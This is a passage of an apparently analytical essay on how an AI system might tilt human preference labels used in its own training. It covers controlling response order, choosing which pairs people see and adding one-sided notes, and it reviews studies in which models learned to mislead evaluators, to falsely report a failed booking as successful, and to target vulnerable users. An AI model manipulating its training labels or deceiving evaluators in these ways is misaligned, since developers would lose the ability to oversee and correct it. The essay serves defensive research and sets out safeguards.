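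Counting how often a system appears first over many pairs would expose unfair randomisation. If the order is randomised fairly, a system that appears in 10,000 pairs should come first in roughly 49% to 51% of them. About 200 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 60 to 40 split.

A model also doesn't necessarily control a script it writes. People can review the code, test it and run it where the model can't change it, and the labels may be used to train a different model. Models therefore have some control over notes and pair selection today, but their control over slots remains hypothetical.

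### Predicting what will move a choice

A system with access to the votes could easily measure a large position effect. If responses were assigned to positions at random, about 13 votes would usually be enough to detect an effect as strong as the one in *Copilot Arena*, while an effect the size of the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference would require about 1,900. Without the votes, the system would have to guess which position helps a response, and general knowledge is a poor guide because the effect ran in opposite directions in these two projects. A wrong guess would lower the chance of winning for the response the system favoured.

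Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, came closest to testing deliberate control of the display. Their participants compared short stretches of play, for example in a game where a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People can judge each stretch by the points scored or by how close the moves came to the best possible ones, and these standards sometimes favour different stretches. The researchers chose one standard and tried to get participants to choose by it.

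Showing people the relevant calculation on the screen or training them beforehand brought their choices close to the chosen standard. Rewording the question also helped, but its effect was significant only for some standards and settings. When trained participants moved to a new kind of task, the training had no effect for one standard, possibly because that standard was too tiring to apply.

The experiment shows that a display's designers can choose a direction in advance and move labels that way. But these designers were trying to make the labels easier to learn from, and people compared moves rather than text. The on-screen calculation also requires a known scoring rule, which most chat responses don't have.

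A system might instead test its choices on simulated people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had GPT-4o-mini play 20 characters who each chose between two messages, then trained small language models on the messages that most of the characters preferred. For product descriptions, the trained version of Llama-3.1-8B won 55.9% of simulated contests against the original. When real people said which description would make them more likely to buy, they picked the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated rate.

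This success may not extend to the position of responses on the screen. El and Zou varied the text, and automated judges often respond to position differently from people. For example, a simulation built on the judges in *BayesJudge* would have predicted the wrong direction for the position effect in *Copilot Arena*.

### How large the tilt could be

If a system always puts the response it favours in the better slot, and that response is no better than its rival on average, it wins at that slot's win rate. This rate is 86% in *Copilot Arena* and, if position caused the gap there, about 53% of decided pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. These rates correspond to log-odds advantages d of 1.815 and 0.13. The table shows how often responses of different quality would win if d were added to the score gap.

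| Win rate without a position effect | Always in the better slot, d = 1.815 | Random slot, d = 1.815 | Always in the better slot, d = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 21% | 11% |
| 15% | 52% | 27% | 17% |
| 30% | 72% | 39% | 33% |
| 50% | 86% | 50% | 53% |

With the larger d, a response that would win only 15% of neutral contests gets a majority when it is shown in the better slot. With the smaller d, a response needs to win about 47% of neutral contests to get a majority from that slot, so the slot reverses only near-ties. An arena that ignored the slot would add all of d to the favoured system's score, about 315 points on the usual scale for the larger d and 23 for the smaller.

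Partial control could also matter. In an interface like *Copilot Arena*'s, a system would win 53.6% of evenly matched pairs if it chose the positions of the responses in 10% of them and left the rest to chance. That is about the share it would win with full control in HelpSteer2-Preference.

These are worst cases, and the larger one probably overstates how much controlling the slot could help a bad response, because a programmer who sees bad code in the upper slot can keep typing without voting. The calculation also assumes the same d for every pair, though Arena's earlier results suggest d may vary. People might also start reading the lower suggestion if the upper one were often worse.

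### Choosing the pairs and writing the notes

A system can also tilt the data without changing anyone's choice, by selecting which pairs people see. Suppose people prefer bulleted lists to prose for 70% of how-to questions and 30% of personal ones, and users ask the two kinds equally often. In a random sample of questions, lists win 50% of comparisons. If the system draws 80% of the pairs from how-to questions, lists win 62%.

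A reward model takes the question as input, so it could learn that lists suit how-to questions and not personal ones. But it would have little evidence about personal questions, and none if the system left them out of the comparisons. Randomising the positions of the responses wouldn't help, because the shift doesn't depend on position.

Liu, Shi and Sun note that collecting preference data often involves adaptive querying, in which earlier results determine which comparisons to request next. Developers do this because it requires fewer labels, but it also lets the current model influence its next dataset. *A Bayesian Choice Model for Eliminating Feedback Loops* (2019) addresses a similar problem in systems that learn which options to offer users. It treats each choice as made only among the options on display, so an option nobody saw doesn't count as rejected. The method needs a record of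 what each person saw.

The system could also tilt choices with notes shown beside the responses. Based on Palta and colleagues' ratings, arguments for a wrong answer and against the correct one would erase a lead of about 1.8 points on social questions. Randomising the slots doesn't remove this effect, and a swap test doesn't detect it, because each note moves with its response.

### What would reward a system for tilting the labels

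In standard RLHF, the last stage of training rewards the model only for the text of its responses, so this stage can't directly strengthen a habit of arranging comparisons in the model's own favour. This is the main weakness of the argument that a system would learn to tilt its own training data, and the theory of influenceable rewards is largely about when training can strengthen such a habit.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. It defines an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would come to behave that way with enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does. In these terms, an incentive to tilt the labels may be present in standard RLHF but not revealed to the model.

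Their experiments show how a change in the training procedure can reveal such an incentive. In one game, cooperating lowers a learner's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Learners that count only the current reward should not cooperate, and ordinary ones almost never did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. After this change, large groups often learned to cooperate, although the reward for each move was the same.

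Even without an outer round of selection, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the learner tended to repeat its moves, it often cooperated twice in a row and credited the second move with the reward the first had earned.

Developers also select among whole models when they train several versions, compare them in human votes and build on the winner. If the versions differed in how they arranged comparisons, this selection would favour the arrangement that won more votes, even without any planning by the models.

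Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that chose the article in the top position. Selecting among copies of the recommender made its click predictions more accurate, but also made it change readers' interests more. The researchers built the simulation so that a top position raises interest in a topic, so the result shows that selection can exploit this effect but doesn't measure its strength in real readers. Rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner inherited the benefit of each move, largely solved the problem in the simple game but not in the recommender.

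*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that pursues a goal while still learning what the goal is. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Succeeding as a banker earns 10 points, and succeeding as a doctor earns 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

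This process is called riggable because the learner's actions can change the goal it should expect to end up with. It would be unriggable if each parent's answer were a separate coin toss, since the expected goal would be the same whichever parent the child asked. It would be uninfluenceable if facts outside the learner's control settled the goal, as when the parents always agree. A learner in a riggable process may even choose an action that is certain to lose reward. If asking the mother loses a point, the child still earns 9 points by asking her and only 1 by asking the father, although asking the father would have been better under either goal.

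Choosing which slot a response appears in resembles choosing which parent to ask in Armstrong and colleagues' example. With d at 1.815, an evenly matched response wins 86% of the time in one slot and 14% in the other, so the slot assignment largely determines the label. Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by the answer the learner would have received under a fixed default behaviour. Assigning slots at random does something similar for comparisons. The analogy is loose, because their learner can predict how its actions affect the answer and acts on that answer in the same run, whereas developers usually collect labels in one stage and train on them in another.

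A system could also change the preferences of the person who answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 points at first and at 100 once he believes them. A system that maximises Bob's ratings at the time he gives them will get him to believe the theories if the interaction lasts more than two steps.

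Carroll and colleagues treat standard RLHF as a case where only the final judgement counts, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A system can therefore gain reward by swaying annotators even within a single step, so shortening the period over which it collects reward doesn't remove the incentive. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allowed unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be useful.

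A slot usually changes only which choice the form records, not what the annotator wants, so it is closer to the choice of parent. A one-sided note is closer to Bob's case because it can change what the annotator believes about the response.

### Experiments with models that learn to win approval

The experiments closest to this theory let models control their text but not the display. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and to argue for its answer. They trained one reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. Thirty-five experienced readers then saw the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct.

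Training with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes raised the share of outputs that readers approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved the answers' accuracy. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, readers accepted the wrong answer 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%. Careless work is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since readers earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for an incorrect one. The trained model learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments with subtle errors.

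In a parallel test on programs, training raised approval by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness. The researchers had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest ones instead of using human labels. Ten students judged the results. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

The experiment shows that approval can rise for bad reasons even when nobody designed the rewards to make the model mislead people. But the researchers fixed the interface and the time limit, and the model could change only its text. The short time limit may also account for part of the effect, because a reader with an hour could check an argument against the passage.

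In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. It learned to exploit the user's limited view even though it didn't control the display.

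In another task, the model gave therapist-style advice. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved normally with everyone else. If a system that controlled the display learned to distinguish between annotators in a similar way, an average over all of them could hide a large effect on a few.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced it only slightly, though the models did better on standard safety tests. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. All of the users were language models whose reactions the researchers designed, so the results show what training on such feedback can produce, but not how many real users would give it.

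As a side effect, El and Zou's training also raised the share of product descriptions with a misrepresentation, from 2.28% to 2.60% in the version they tested on people. That version increased simulated sales by 5.9 points. Their abstract pairs the 14% relative rise in misrepresentation with a 6.3-point sales gain, but that gain came from a different training method. Of the three experiments, this one is the closest to pairwise comparison because the audience chose between two messages, but again the models controlled only the text.

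### Repeated labels and filters

Asking more people doesn't remove a tilt if they all see the same arrangement. Suppose three annotators judge two equally good responses, and each independently picks the one in the favored slot 86% of the time. The majority then picks it 95% of the time, and among pairs where all three agree, it wins 99.6% of the time. If each annotator picks it 53% of the time, these figures are 54% and 59%.

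Unless the system can influence the random draw, drawing the order separately for each annotator removes the tilt from slots, since neither response then gets the better slot more often. The system could still tilt the data through notes or the choice of pairs, because random order doesn't affect either.

### When shifted labels train a disposition

A system that fully controlled which response went in which slot would not necessarily bias the reward model, because a reward model that scores one response at a time doesn't take the slot as input. If the system gave the better slot to responses that had nothing in common, the labels would be noisier but wouldn't favor any kind of text.

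The favoured responses must share a feature that the reward model can detect. This could be a particular system's style, if each pair compares that system's response with another's. If both responses come from the model in training, the slots would have to favour a kind of response instead, such as those with lists.

Suppose responses with and without lists are equally good, but the one with a list gets the better slot 60% of the time. With d at 1.815, responses with lists would win 57% of the comparisons, and a reward model would score them about 0.29 higher. If they always got the better slot, the score gap would be the full 1.815.

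Full control of the display would matter even with the small d of 0.13. Under the idealised formula for the last stage of training, a model that used lists in half of its responses would come to use them in 96% with β at 0.04, and in 75% with β at 0.12. A position effect too small to matter under random order could change a model's style if one style consistently appeared in the favoured slot.

Later labels might not correct the change quickly. If 96% of a model's responses contain lists, fewer than 8% of independently drawn pairs will include one response with a list and one without, so few annotators can choose a response without one. Developers can limit this by including responses from other models or earlier versions. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user's up and down votes caused lasting changes in a model's behaviour towards everyone, though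 that user was steering the model on purpose.

A system can use length and tone to tilt its training data without controlling the display, because the reward model sees both directly. Any system that can write persuasively can already do this, and the results of Wen and colleagues show a system learning to do so in training. A system that also controls the slots can favour features that people don't otherwise prefer.

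### Which safeguard breaks which condition

The argument needs all five conditions, so developers can stop a particular kind of tilt by breaking one of them.

| Safeguard | Condition it breaks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random slots, drawn outside the system's reach | The system controls the slot | Notes, choice of pairs, length and tone |
| Logged displays | The shift survives the developers' checks | Anything the log doesn't record |
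| Repeated pairs with the order swapped | The shift survives repeated labels | Notes that move with a response, choice of pairs |
| Notes withheld from a random share of annotators | The shift survives the developers' checks | Choice of pairs, length and tone |
| A random share of pairs that no model selected | The system controls which pairs people see | Slots and notes, unless also randomised |

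Randomly assigning responses to slots is the strongest protection against a system exploiting display order, but only if the system can't change the code that assigns them. A model could still write that code if people reviewed it and then ran it where the model had no access. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the expected label would then not depend on any choice the system makes about order.

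A log should record each response's slot, any notes, the time the annotator had, and the pairs that the system considered but didn't show. Developers can then use the slots to correct for d and to test whether long responses, responses with lists or one system's responses appeared more often in one slot. A 50-50 split overall wouldn't rule out such a pattern. The system must also have no control over the log, or the log could have the same fault as the display.

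Swapped pairs provide a check that doesn't depend on a correct log, as long as someone other than the system confirms that the swap happened. The flip rate is better at detecting large effects than small ones. If the responses are equally good and the choices independent, a d of 0.13 raises it only from 50% to 50.2%. A better way to detect a small effect is to count how often the first slot wins across the swapped pairs, which would take roughly 950 pairs judged in both orders.

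Randomizing slots, keeping logs and swapping pairs don't prevent a response from misleading annotators with its argument. Wen and colleagues tried to detect such arguments from a model's internal activations, using a method that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The method did no better than chance on their own models, which had become misleading without anyone intending it. Developers would need to compare labels with independently established answers, or give annotators the time and evidence to check the claims.

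Developers also need to settle the rules for a round of comparisons before it starts. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, since a learner could then gain by influencing the modifications. Developers have good reasons to change a form partway through, for example to fix a confusing question. They could wait until the round ends, or have a sample of pairs labeled under both versions of the form and measure the effect of the change.
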